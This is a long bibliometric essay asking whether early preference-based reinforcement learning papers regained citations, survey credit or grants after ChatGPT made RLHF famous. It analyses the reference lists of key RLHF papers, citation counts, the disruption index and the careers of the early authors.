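Career citation totals are available, but they do not show whether citations to the early papers rose after ChatGPT. Rankless' *Riad Akrour*, a profile page built from OpenAlex data, gives two totals for the first author of the Paris papers: 528 citations over 46 papers and 95 citations over 10 papers. The smaller figure counts only citations from indexed papers that have themselves been cited, which would hide a recent surge because new papers have had little time to be cited. The larger figure has no such restriction, but it covers all of Akrour's work, including later research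 on robot learning, and has no breakdown by year. It cannot show how many citations went to the three preference-learning papers, or when.

The survey by Wirth and colleagues has an undated total of 409 citations on an aggregator site. That is more than three times the 2012 framework paper's 120, although the two figures probably come from different databases and the true ratio could be quite different. The gap suggests that some of the missing citations may have gone to the survey. The 2012 paper offers a formal framework for PbRL, while the survey offers a unified one and also covers later methods. An author writing about RLHF in 2024 who wanted one reference for the older field would reasonably choose the survey. Interest in PbRL could therefore have grown after ChatGPT without increasing citations to the framework paper.

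Some evidence suggests that the survey did not simply take citations from the framework paper. The framework paper's citation count rose in 2018, the survey's first full year, and stayed high for the next three years. If the survey did draw citations away, it did so too late or too little to offset the new interest. Yearly citation counts for the survey would be the most useful addition to this evidence, since they could show whether readers returned to the field even if they did not return to its first papers.

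### What control papers would have to show

A flat count can hide a gain if similar papers were losing citations. Most papers in a fast-moving field are eventually cited less, and the framework paper was eleven years old by 2023. Robotics researchers may have been citing it less while researchers interested in language models took their place. Robot-learning papers of about the same age that don't involve preferences could serve as controls.

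No suitable set of control papers with yearly counts turned up, so this comparison remains undone. One can still work out what the controls would have to show. The relative gain is the framework paper's ratio of 0.96 divided by the ratio for the controls:

- If the controls also held steady, the relative gain is 0.96 and ChatGPT made no visible difference.
- If the controls lost a quarter of their yearly citations, the relative gain is about 1.3, with a range of at least 0.8 to 2.0.
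- If the controls lost half, the relative gain is about 1.9, and the framework paper did far better than its peers.
- If the controls gained half, the relative gain is about 0.64, and the paper fell behind.

A loss of a quarter is quite plausible for papers of this age, so RLHF may still have given them a modest benefit. A loss of half is harder to believe, because the field was growing fast enough to offset much of the effect of age.

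### Could OpenAlex have missed a surge?

All the yearly counts come from OpenAlex, whose coverage of conference citations may have worsened after 2021. Most papers on RLHF are preprints or conference papers, so OpenAlex might have missed a surge in citations from them.

A constant undercount would not hide a surge. What matters is whether coverage changed. Let q₁ be the fraction of real citations that OpenAlex recorded from 2018 to 2022 and q₂ the fraction it recorded from 2023 to 2025. Then

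observed ratio = true ratio · q₂/q₁.

With an observed ratio of 0.96, citations could have doubled only if OpenAlex's coverage fell by slightly more than half (q₂/q₁ ≈ 0.48), for example from 60% of citations before ChatGPT to about 29% afterwards. For citations to have risen by half, coverage would have had to fall by a little more than a third.

The framework paper's citations give some reason to take this seriously. They averaged 11.75 a year from 2018 to 2021, then dropped to 7 in both 2022 and 2023, just after the loss of Microsoft's data. If the whole drop came from missing records and coverage never recovered, the average of 12 citations for 2024 and 2025 would correspond to about 20 a year at the old coverage, about 70% above the 2018 to 2021 average.

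Both assumptions are doubtful. The drop could easily be chance, since the ratio of 0.60 has a range of 0.3 to 1.1. OpenAlex has also been filling its gaps, so a lasting loss of coverage on that scale is unlikely. If coverage did recover, the return to 12 citations a year only restores the old level. The drop could also have been real, with the recovery in 2024 coming from papers that researchers began after ChatGPT and published a year or more later. The counts are too small to choose between these explanations. Even the 70% rise would be far below the growth of machine learning over the same years, though it might be large compared with the change for other papers from 2012.

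Yearly citation counts from Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar would give a more direct test, but none turned up for any of the eight papers. Totals from the same database at the end of 2019, 2022 and 2025 would also be enough, because the differences between them would give the citations added in the three years before ChatGPT and the three years after it. The undated totals on aggregator sites are not enough, since a count of 409 is compatible with a surge, a steady rise or a decline in yearly citations.

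## Whom did the papers that built RLHF for language models cite?

Christiano and colleagues cited six of the eight early papers in 2017. The three OpenAI papers that carried the method from Atari games to InstructGPT cited none of them. Work from Stanford cited one of the early papers again in 2023. These findings come directly from the reference lists, so they avoid the main weakness of the yearly counts, which depended on how well a database matches citations.

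### Five reference lists

After 2017, researchers replaced the simulated robot with a language model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used larger models and about 65,000 human comparisons, and people preferred the resulting summaries to ones written by humans. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to instructions of all kinds in 2022. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues simplified it by removing the separate reward model.

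| Later paper | Early papers cited | Which ones | Bradley and Terry (1952) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 6 of 8 | Akrour 2011, 2012 and 2014; Fürnkranz 2012; Wilson 2012; Wirth 2016 | Cited |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 0 | | Not cited |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 0 | | Not cited |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 0 | | Not cited |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | 1 of 8 | Busa-Fekete 2014 | Cited |

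Both papers missing from the 2017 list came from the German circle. Omitting the 2011 paper by Cheng and colleagues matters little, because the list includes its journal successor, the 2012 framework paper. The 2014 paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues is a more substantial omission, and the only one of the two to reappear in 2023.

### What the 2017 paper acknowledged

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as *APRIL* and *Programming by Feedback*, and that their way of collecting feedback closely follows the Oregon paper. They also placed the early papers in a "long line of work" on learning from human ratings or rankings.

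Christiano and colleagues then explained what had to change. The Paris experiments involved small discrete problems or continuous ones with four degrees of freedom. The simulated robots of 2017 had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari games came without hand-made features. The Oregon method assumed that reward measured the distance to an unknown target policy. It also required a simulator that could start from any chosen state, whereas the 2017 clips generally began in different states. Christiano and colleagues doubted that the Oregon method would extend to complex tasks or work with real people. They described their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning.

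*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* cited the earlier paper *APRIL* for the idea that an algorithm should ideally ask the question with the highest expected value of information, but left this to future work. Its own algorithm trained several reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. The paper called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

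Neither the paper nor OpenAI's public announcement presented the idea as new. In the announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (June 2017), OpenAI linked to earlier studies of human feedback, including *APRIL*, and said that the new method scaled the approach up to much more complicated tasks.

### Where the early papers dropped out

The break in citations to early work came in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues mentioned a "long history of work learning such models from humans through interaction" without giving a reference for it. The deep learning examples later in that sentence date from 2017 and 2018. Only one of the 48 works in their reference list predates 2014, a 2008 paper on choosing which data to label.

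Stiennon and colleagues cited 73 works, nine of them from before 2011, when the first of the early preference-learning papers appeared, so a preference for recent work can't explain their list. The oldest is Rensis Likert's 1932 work on measuring attitudes. They traced their reward model to "learning to rank", the study of how to order search results, and cited examples going back to 1989.

Tracing RLHF to learning to rank is partly right. Fitting a score to judgements of which item is better is older than PbRL, and Akrour and colleagues used a ranking method from that tradition in 2011. But in PbRL the agent also searches for better behaviour, which learning to rank does not involve. For training agents with human feedback, Stiennon and colleagues cited only the 2017 paper and a 2018 sequel by Ibarz and colleagues, who added demonstrations to the comparisons.

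The InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al., 2022) described RLHF as "originally developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games", citing the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and its sequel. This is fair for the version that used deep neural networks, but a newcomer would probably conclude that the idea began in 2017, which Christiano and colleagues had taken care not to suggest. The oldest work in InstructGPT's reference list dates from 2013.

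Paul Christiano co-wrote all four OpenAI papers, and Jan Leike co-wrote the first and the last. At least one author of each paper had therefore compared the early work with his own in print, so the omissions were not due to ignorance of it.

The early papers also remained easy to find. All three later OpenAI papers cite the 2017 paper, whose reference list includes six of the eight early papers. All three also cite *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Leike and colleagues that cites the 2012 framework paper. But citation databases count only direct references, so citations to InstructGPT did not add to the early papers' counts.

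### The return of one paper in 2023

Rafailov and colleagues had a mathematical reason to look back to 1952. In the usual method, reinforcement learning pushes the language model π towards answers with a high reward, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to a reference model π_ref. For a request x and an answer y, the best model under this objective satisfies

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x),

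where Z(x) depends only on the request and is expensive to compute. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers respond to the same request, so Z(x) cancels. What remains predicts human choices from the language model's own probabilities, and ordinary supervised training can fit it without a separate reward model. The cancellation depends on the form of the preference model, so a reference to Bradley and Terry identifies an assumption the reader needs to know about.

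Rafailov and colleagues cited the 2014 paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues in a paragraph on learning from preferences outside language, listing it among methods that first estimate a hidden scoring function and then optimise it. That description fits poorly, because Busa-Fekete and colleagues evolved policies directly from pairwise comparisons. Their paper would have served better as a precedent for doing without a separate reward model. In the paragraph on language models, Rafailov and colleagues credited the 2017 paper and a study of robots handing objects to people for general methods of learning from preferences.

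*Direct Preference Optimization* appeared in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT, but a single citation is very weak evidence that ChatGPT revived interest in the early work. The change of authors explains the citation at least as well. The team worked at Stanford, and one member, Chelsea Finn, had published on learning rewards for robots before the 2017 paper appeared. Researchers in that field had more reason to know PbRL by name.

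### Robotics kept citing the early work

Researchers who still worked on robots and control continued to cite the early papers. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, November 2021) presents a set of standard tests for preference-based methods, with simulated robots that walk, press a button or sweep an object into a target. It cites Akrour and colleagues' 2011 paper, the Oregon paper, Bradley and Terry, and the TAMER paper. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so later citations from this line of research cannot simply be attributed to its success.

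The early work gets only partial credit even in this list. Lee and colleagues use the name "preference-based RL" throughout, but when they introduce it, they cite the 2017 paper and two of its successors. They cite none of the German papers, although the 2012 framework paper has the name in its title.

Lee and colleagues also did not cite *Programming by Feedback*, which had tackled the problem of unreliable teachers in 2014. To make their tests more realistic, they simulated teachers with various faults. One gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, another chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and a third gave too much weight to the end of a clip. The two algorithms they tested learned fairly well from correct answers but often did badly when the teacher could be wrong. Lee and colleagues noted that some earlier studies had simulated perfect teachers, and their examples all dated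 from 2017 or later. Readers looking for ways to handle unreliable teachers would not have learned about the 2014 method from their paper.

### Did the credit go to Bradley and Terry instead?

All four later papers in the chain cite Christiano and colleagues, who scaled up the method in 2017. Three of them, the OpenAI papers of 2019 to 2022, cite neither Bradley and Terry's 1952 statistical model nor the work between the two.

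They still used the mathematics. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four answers and modelled the probability of choosing answer b as

P(b) = exp r(b) / ( exp r(1) + exp r(2) + exp r(3) + exp r(4) ).

With two answers instead of four, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Stiennon and colleagues used pairs and wrote the probability of preferring A to B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Multiplying the top and bottom of that fraction by e^(r(A)) gives the Bradley-Terry formula. By 2019 these researchers treated the formula as a standard training objective that needed no citation.

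OpenAI's papers stopped citing the Bradley-Terry model and the early preference-learning papers at the same time. *Direct Preference Optimization* comes closest to the suspected pattern of favoring the model over the early papers, because the model is central to its argument and the one early paper it cites is marginal. *B-Pref* cites both the model and two early papers.

Citation totals could show whether the wider literature follows the same pattern, but the available figures are too sparse. They include no dated totals or yearly counts for the 2017 paper or InstructGPT, and only the two conflicting totals from 2024 for Bradley and Terry. A count of papers that cite both the 1952 and 2017 papers would be more useful than any total, since most of those papers would concern learning from human feedback.

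### Obliteration by incorporation

The sociologist Robert Merton called it "obliteration by incorporation" when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. A paper can also lose citations when readers credit its idea to the later work where they learned it. In both cases the paper's citation count understates how widely its idea is used, and the understatement can be largest for the most successful ideas.

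The Bradley-Terry formula is a clear example of the first kind. Christiano and colleagues cited a source for it in 2017, but Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked on that paper, also co-wrote papers in 2019 and 2020 that used the formula without a citation. The learning loop of the early papers is an example of the second kind. It was still new to most language researchers in 2019, so the later OpenAI papers did cite a source for it, but they cited the 2017 paper instead of the early ones.

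Later papers continued this pattern. Ouyang and colleagues said their overall procedure followed the 2019 and 2020 papers, and Rafailov and colleagues took their outline of RLHF from the 2019 paper. Both still cited the 2017 paper for the general idea, but they took their working details from more recent papers. If this continues, the 2017 paper could eventually lose credit, as the papers it built on did.

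The omission of early papers from these few reference lists does not show that those papers lost citations overall. Yearly citations to the 2012 framework paper rose in 2018, just after the 2017 paper appeared, and then stayed roughly level. The 2017 paper may have led some readers to its sources and led others to cite it instead, and these effects would partly cancel in a yearly count.

### What the disruption index would measure

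The disruption index is meant to detect this kind of replacement. It takes one paper, here called F, and sorts later papers into three groups. Let n_i be the number that cite F but none of the works in F's reference list, n_j the number that cite F and at least one of those works, and n_k the number that cite at least one of those works but not F. Then

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k).

The index runs from −1 to 1. It is high when authors cite F instead of its predecessors and low when they cite F along with them.

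In an invented example, ten later papers cite F or its references. Five cite only F, two cite both F and an older work, and three cite only the older works. This gives D = (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3. If the two papers that cite both had left out the older works, the groups would be 7, 0 and 3, and D would rise to 0.7 with no change in F itself. A high value may therefore mean that F made earlier work obsolete, or merely that authors stopped citing that work.

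I found no published value for the 2017 paper, and the standard index would suit it badly. The paper cites very popular works, such as the main papers on learning Atari games. Thousands of later papers that have nothing to do with human feedback cite these works, and all of them would add to n_k and pull D towards zero.

The index can also misclassify individual papers. Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. cite the 2017 paper but nothing from its reference list, so both would count towards n_i. InstructGPT would count towards n_j, as if it had cited the earlier work on preferences, but the only reference it shares with the 2017 paper is *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI.

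A narrower version that counts only the six early papers in the 2017 list as predecessors would work better. Four of the five later papers would then fall in the first group, and only *B-Pref* in the second. *Direct Preference Optimization* would be in the first group because the one early paper it cites is not in the 2017 list. The five papers were chosen for their importance and are not a representative sample of the literature, but the same sorting could be done for every paper that cites the 2017 one.

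### Is this just normal citation practice?

Authors usually cite the nearest method they can use, and by that standard the omissions look reasonable. Ziegler and colleagues took human comparisons from the 2017 paper. Research on generating music and dialogue gave them a penalty that stops the language model from drifting too far from ordinary text. They could hardly have applied a weighted sum of a robot's sensor readings, or an evolutionary search over a small network, to a model with 774 million parameters. A research article also need not repeat the history of its field, and the 2017 paper had already credited the early authors.

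This defence explains why the authors did not need the early papers, but it does not fully explain how they chose their references. Stiennon and colleagues also cited uses of human feedback in dialogue, translation, story generation and several other language tasks as related work, without saying that their method came from them. Ouyang and colleagues gave nearly the same list. Both groups cited language work that was merely similar to their own, but apparently cited robotics work only when their method derived directly from it. That is a common way to limit a related-work section, and there is no sign that anyone meant to slight the early authors.

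The word "originally" in the InstructGPT paper is harder to defend, because the cited source contradicts it. It also appeared in the paper that many newcomers to RLHF probably read first. Some of those readers went on to write about the method, and they had little reason to look for older work unless they checked the 2017 paper's reference list.

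## Do surveys of RLHF credit the early work?

The most thorough survey of RLHF credits the early work generously, citing seven of the eight early papers and tracing the method's origin to two of them. However, two of its four authors had co-written early papers. Two other accounts from the year after ChatGPT, both by people outside the groups that wrote the early papers, mostly omit those papers and instead cite the 2017 survey of PbRL by Wirth and colleagues. Surveys are worth examining separately because newcomers often read them first and because researchers may cite a survey instead of its sources.

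### Three accounts from 2023

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reviews the whole field, with more attention to robots and other control problems than to language models. The preprint came out in December 2023 and a journal version in 2025. The counts below come from a revision with references up to 2024. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) catalogues what can go wrong with the method, mainly in language models. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the ideas behind reward models and the assumptions that came with them.

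| Work | Date | Scope | Early papers cited | Early authors on the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues | December 2023 | RLHF in general, mainly for control | 7 of 8 | Hüllermeier and Weng |
| Casper and colleagues | 2023 | Flaws of RLHF, mainly in language models | At most 2 of 8 | None |
| Lambert and colleagues | October 2023 | History and risks of reward models | None in its summary of early RLHF work | None |

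Casper and colleagues left out all three Paris papers and three of the four German ones. Lambert and colleagues gave two references for early work on RLHF, the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues. Thomas Krendl Gilbert co-wrote both the Casper and Lambert papers, so the two are not fully independent. The table covers only three works from a single year, too few to show how surveys treat the early papers on average.

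All three RLHF surveys cite the 2017 survey. Casper and colleagues list it among works showing that machine learning took up preference data "early on", although it came out six months after the paper by Christiano and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that they cite the survey in place of the older papers it covers.

### What Kaufmann and colleagues credit, and to whom

Kaufmann and colleagues write that RLHF in its modern form originated in preference-based reinforcement learning, which Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues introduced independently in 2011. The claim of independence is plausible because both groups presented their work at the same conference that year. This account of RLHF's origins is also far more specific than the one in the InstructGPT paper, which starts in 2017.

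Hüllermeier, one of the survey's authors, co-wrote three of the seven early papers it cites: the 2011 paper by Cheng and colleagues, the 2012 framework paper and the 2014 paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues. Weng, another of the survey's authors, also co-wrote the 2014 paper. Without these self-citations, the survey still cites four of the five early papers that its authors did not write. One of the four, the 2016 Darmstadt paper, comes from the circle of Fürnkranz, who had written two early papers with Hüllermeier. A stricter count of outside recognition would exclude it too, leaving two papers from Paris and one from Oregon.

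Self-citation explains less than half of the list, but it may explain which papers reappeared. Hüllermeier co-wrote both of the early papers that Christiano and colleagues had left out. Kaufmann and colleagues omitted only *APRIL*, one of the two papers whose basic approach Christiano and colleagues said they followed. Together, the two reference lists cover all eight early papers. The survey does cite a different *APRIL*, a 2018 study of text summarisation, which could be mistaken for the original when counting citations.

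Kaufmann and colleagues' attention to the German papers is more surprising because their survey concentrates on methods that learn a reward model and then train a policy with it. Cheng and colleagues taught an agent to rank its actions, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues evolved policies directly from comparisons, so neither method fits that description. Akrour's 2011 method, which learned an estimate of a policy's value, is much closer to RLHF. Naming the Paris and German papers together is fair if the subject is learning from preferences in general, but it gives the German work too much credit for the reward model.

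Kaufmann and colleagues also help explain why newcomers miss the connection between preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) and RLHF. Christiano and colleagues used the term PbRL in 2017, yet later authors often cite their paper as a founding work of RLHF. The name RLHF spread in 2021 and 2022, at first as another name for PbRL. Kaufmann and colleagues now treat PbRL as the part of RLHF that uses relative judgements, such as comparisons and rankings, while RLHF also includes corrections, advice and comments in ordinary language. By that definition, training InstructGPT on ranked answers was PbRL.

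Kaufmann and colleagues point to a 2020 paper by Jeon, Milli and Dragan that used a narrower definition of PbRL, limiting it to learning a policy directly from preferences. Under that definition, RLHF would look like a new approach, and Akrour's 2011 method would hardly count as PbRL. Kaufmann and colleagues lean slightly toward this view themselves when they describe the 2017 survey as covering mostly methods without a reward model. In 2013, however, Wirth and Fürnkranz considered methods that learn a numerical score predominant.

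### Credit for much older ancestors

Retroactive citation means citing an older work as an ancestor after a later success has made people interested in its origins. It is common in the accounts from 2023, but much of the credit went to works far older than the early preference-learning papers. Lambert and colleagues started with Aristotle's *Topics* and the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to consider how probable a good or evil is as well as how great. They then traced the history through Jeremy Bentham, Frank Ramsey and the mathematics of optimal control to modern reinforcement learning. Casper and colleagues traced RLHF to revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that infers people's goals from their choices, and cited a 2016 book on it.

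These claims are about related ideas and give little evidence of what the engineers used. The engineers didn't need the *Port-Royal Logic* to build InstructGPT, for example. Lambert and colleagues had a good reason to go back so far, because they wanted to expose assumptions that RLHF had inherited, some of them centuries old. They also stated that their history was not meant as a survey.

But the early papers would have helped with that purpose too. One assumption on their list is that every preference can be quantified and measured. The 2012 framework paper had already relaxed that assumption within reinforcement learning by allowing pairs of policies that have no ranking. Similarly, Casper and colleagues discuss how tired or hurried evaluators make mistakes, but do not cite *Programming by Feedback*, which had included such mistakes in its model of the user nine years earlier. Both surveys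 therefore left out a relevant result as well as some history.

Lambert and colleagues observed that the RLHF literature rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although inferring a reward from behaviour is closely related to training a reward model. They attributed this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable version of RLHF. The same explanation would fit the neglect of the early PbRL papers.

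In the history chapter of his later book on RLHF, Lambert says he focuses on recent work that led to ChatGPT and does not offer a full review. This makes the absence of older work easier to defend, because stating the limit avoids misleading readers about where the idea began.

It is harder to say whether the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues counts as retroactive citation. Hüllermeier and Weng had worked on learning from preferences for years and would surely have cited most of these papers in any survey of the subject. But they might not have written one in 2023 without ChatGPT, which they name as the main example of the applications driving interest in the field. They considered the 2017 survey the last comparable one, and they found the only other review of PbRL in their overview, from 2022, far less comprehensive. ChatGPT may therefore have prompted the survey without much influencing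 its choice of early papers.

### A name in a list, a historical claim or an explanation

A database counts one citation whether a survey mentions a work in passing or spends a page on it, but readers learn much more from the page. Casper and colleagues mention Knox and Stone's TAMER only in a list, between the Netflix Prize (a contest in predicting film ratings) and the 2017 survey, so readers learn little more than that TAMER exists and is fairly old.

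Kaufmann and colleagues trace RLHF to 2011 and say what the two papers contributed, a historical claim that another historian could dispute. They briefly state the idea, which is to learn an objective from comparisons between behaviours, or between actions in a given state, instead of from numerical rewards. The survey's introduction does not describe either algorithm.

The same survey explains the Bradley-Terry model in full, including the formula and the rule for fitting a reward function to recorded choices. A reader could fit a simple reward model from this passage without opening the 1952 paper. A reader who wants to know how Akrour's robot learned its way through the maze still has to look elsewhere. A full explanation therefore gives an early paper the most credit, but it also leaves readers with the least reason to consult and cite the original.

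### The years of a survey's references

*Reference publication year spectroscopy* is a method for finding the older works on which a field depends. *Detecting the historical roots of research fields by reference publication year spectroscopy* (2014) introduced it. Researchers collect the papers on a topic, pool their reference lists and count the references by each cited work's publication year. If a field relies heavily on one classic, the counts peak in the year it was published. Thor (2018) calls this a backward view, in contrast to the usual forward view, which starts from an older paper and counts the later works that cite it.

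Recent years nearly always have more references than distant ones, so a raw count can hide a peak. A common remedy is to compare the count n in year y with the median of the five years around it:

d(y) = n(y) − median( n(y−2), n(y−1), n(y), n(y+1), n(y+2) ).

The revised survey by Kaufmann and colleagues has 387 references. The counts and medians below are new calculations from that list. The last column shows how many of the eight early papers the survey cites from each year.

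| Year | References | Five-year median | Difference | Early papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 2012 | 10 | 6 | +4 | 2 |
| 2013 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 0 |
| 2014 | 5 | 7 | −2 | 2 |
| 2015 | 6 | 7 | −1 | 0 |
| 2016 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2017 | 14 | 13 | +1 | 0 |
| 2018 | 26 | 14 | +12 | 0 |

With counts this low, the small peak in 2012, a difference of four references, could easily be chance. The early papers account for only two of that year's ten references. The others include a textbook on active learning and a study of how question order affects survey answers. The clear peak is in 2018, when many of the references are on deep reinforcement learning and robotics. Just over two-thirds of the references (267) date from 2020 or later.

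Kaufmann and colleagues deliberately concentrated on work published after 2017 because Wirth and colleagues had covered the earlier period. This keeps the counts for 2011 to 2016 low and makes RLHF appear to have its roots in 2018, but it doesn't contradict the account in their introduction. The seven early papers make up 16% of the 44 references from those six years, a substantial share for such a small group.

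A single survey is also a poor input for this method. Haunschild describes the proper input as a set of publications on a field or topic, in which a classic can appear hundreds of times. Each work appears only once in a survey's reference list, so Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper and the oldest item, Louis Thurstone's 1927 article on comparative judgement, count no more than a minor workshop paper. In the pooled reference lists of thousands of RLHF papers, 1952 would probably stand out clearly.

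Publication dates add further errors. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning counts towards 2018 because the survey cites the second edition, but the first edition appeared in 1998. The survey dates the preprint by Ziegler and colleagues to 2020, although they first posted it in 2019.

The method could test for retroactive citation directly if it were applied to a larger set. A researcher could pool the references of all RLHF papers from 2021, do the same for 2024, and compare the share of each pool that goes to works from 2011 to 2014. That share should normally fall as the works age. If it rose because of citations to the early preference-learning papers, that would be good evidence that researchers had gone back to them after ChatGPT.

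### Do surveys send readers back to the originals?

Surveys can draw citations away from the papers they cite, though they could also make those papers easier to find. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) followed millions of journal articles before and after a review cited them. Most of the reviewed articles lost citations, because later authors tended to cite the review instead. Times Higher Education's *Literature reviews ‘poach attention’ from original research* put the average loss at 38% for each review that included a paper.

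McMahan and McFarland found that a review simplifies its field into a story about a few exemplary works, typically ones that connect separate clusters of research. Those works gain attention while the rest lose it. Christiano and colleagues' paper is the obvious connecting work here because it links PbRL to deep reinforcement learning and, through that, to language models. Among the early papers, the two from 2011 are the most likely to gain attention because Kaufmann and colleagues present them as the origin of the field. The other five early papers they cite would be more likely to lose attention.

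It is uncertain how well these findings apply to RLHF. McMahan and McFarland counted only articles in *Annual Reviews* journals as reviews. Editors invite established experts to write these articles, so readers may treat them as more authoritative than a survey that first appears as a preprint. Researchers in fast-moving fields may also keep citing individual methods because they need to compare their results with them.

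The 2012 framework paper, which Kaufmann and colleagues cite, offers a rough test. It averaged 10.8 citations a year in OpenAlex from 2018 to 2022. A 38% loss would leave about 6.7 a year, or 13 over 2024 and 2025, the first two full years after the survey appeared. It received 24, so there is no sign of a loss from its earlier level. The paper could still have lost citations it would otherwise have gained. But for a 38% loss to leave 12 a year, it would otherwise have received about 19 a year, nearly double its earlier rate. There is no evidence in the record of so large a hidden increase, though one paper's counts cannot rule it out.

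The reference lists from 2023 give more direct evidence that researchers cite surveys in place of the original papers. For early work on learning from preferences, Lambert and colleagues cited the 2017 survey and none of the early papers. Casper and colleagues did much the same in their introduction. Even Kaufmann and colleagues, who did cite the early papers, refer readers to the 2017 survey for the period before 2017 and call their own work its "canonical continuation". Authors who want a single reference for the whole subject can now cite this newer survey, which could reduce citations to both the 2017 survey and the early papers.

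Clancy concluded in *Literature reviews and innovation* that review articles receive significantly more citations on average than ordinary papers. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues may therefore already have more than the 120 citations that OpenAlex lists for the framework paper. No OpenAlex count was found for the survey, and a Google Scholar total would not allow a fair comparison.

Even a matching total would show only that the survey is popular. To test whether it leads readers to the early work, one could compare how often papers that cite the survey also cite one of the 2011 papers with how often RLHF papers that do not cite the survey do so. A higher share among papers that cite the survey would suggest that it does, although its readers may already have been more interested in the field's history.

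## Did the early authors and their groups gain money or influence?

Since ChatGPT appeared, two of the early authors, Riad Akrour in France and Eyke Hüllermeier in Germany, have won public grants for learning from human preferences. These gains are fairly ordinary. Akrour's grant pays for a small team, and Hüllermeier had held grants on the same subject long before ChatGPT. Most of the other posts and honours either came too early for ChatGPT to be the cause or are normal late in a successful career.

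### What would count as a gain

To avoid picking out successes after the fact, this section uses a list of nine people fixed in advance: Akrour, Michèle Sebag and Marc Schoenauer from the Paris papers; Johannes Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier, Christian Wirth, Róbert Busa-Fekete and Paul Weng from the German ones; and Aaron Wilson from the Oregon one. Some kinds of gain take longer to arrange than others, so the earliest date at which ChatGPT could have caused a gain depends on its kind.

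| Gain | Earliest plausible date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grant for RLHF or preference learning | Late 2023 | Writing and reviewing a proposal takes most of a year |
| New post or research group | Mid-2023 | Employers advertise and select months ahead |
| Prize or election to an academy | During 2023 | Committees need nominations first |
| Invited talk on preferences | Spring 2023 | Organisers book speakers months ahead |
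| Move to an AI laboratory, or a joint project with one | Early 2023 | Companies can act quickly |

These dates are rough estimates. Gains that came before ChatGPT's release can't be due to it, and later gains need evidence beyond their timing to link them to it.

### Akrour's path away from preferences and back

Akrour was the first author of all three Paris papers, so he stood to benefit more than most if the success of RLHF rewarded its forerunners. According to his slides for a November 2024 talk, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, he completed a doctorate on PbRL in 2014 at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, under Sebag and Schoenauer. Fürnkranz was one of the two reviewers of the thesis, according to *Robust Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2014), a record kept by the Paris laboratory LRI.

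Akrour then spent more than six years at Darmstadt on robotics and entropy regularisation, a technique that stops a policy from settling on one behaviour too quickly. After six months at Aalto University in Finland, he joined Inria in Lille in 2022 to work on deep reinforcement learning. He describes the post as permanent on his former Darmstadt homepage.

He was publishing on other subjects while OpenAI took the method from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. DBLP's list of his publications, as of September 2024, includes the 2017 survey and a 2018 robotics paper on learning from human preferences, but no later title that mentions preferences or human feedback. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 did not lead to his Lille post that year, since Inria would have had to choose him before the release.

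He has since returned to the subject. The French research agency ANR gave him 292,376 euros for NeuRL, a four-year project that began in February 2024. By the time of his talk, a research engineer and a doctoral student had started work on it.

The grant came from the agency's 2023 call, so ChatGPT could have influenced it, but the proposal suggests other influences. In his summary of the project, *Neuro-Incremental Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Akrour credited reinforcement learning with successes in games and mentioned neither RLHF nor language models. His example is an AI that manages a farm through a harvesting season according to the farmer's preferences. He mainly proposes a neural network that grows as it learns. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, Akrour and his colleagues in Lille posted a preprint on what looks like a forerunner of that idea. The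 farm simulator also dates from 2022. ChatGPT may have made the reviewers more receptive to a project on human preferences, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026) trained a varied population of agents instead of a single one, so that the behaviours a person compares differ clearly. Their method was considerably more robust when evaluators made mistakes comparing similar behaviours, a problem Akrour had already studied in *Programming by Feedback*.

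### What Akrour says about RLHF

In the 2024 talk, Akrour treated PbRL and RLHF as two names for the same thing, with RLHF used mostly for training language models, which he set aside. He sorted the methods by whether they learn a reward first. His own 2014 method and that of Christiano and colleagues do, while the methods in the 2012 framework paper and *Direct Preference Optimization* do not. Each early paper, the 2014 one from Paris and the 2012 one from Germany, is therefore grouped with a famous later paper, but a shared design does not show that one group took it from the other.

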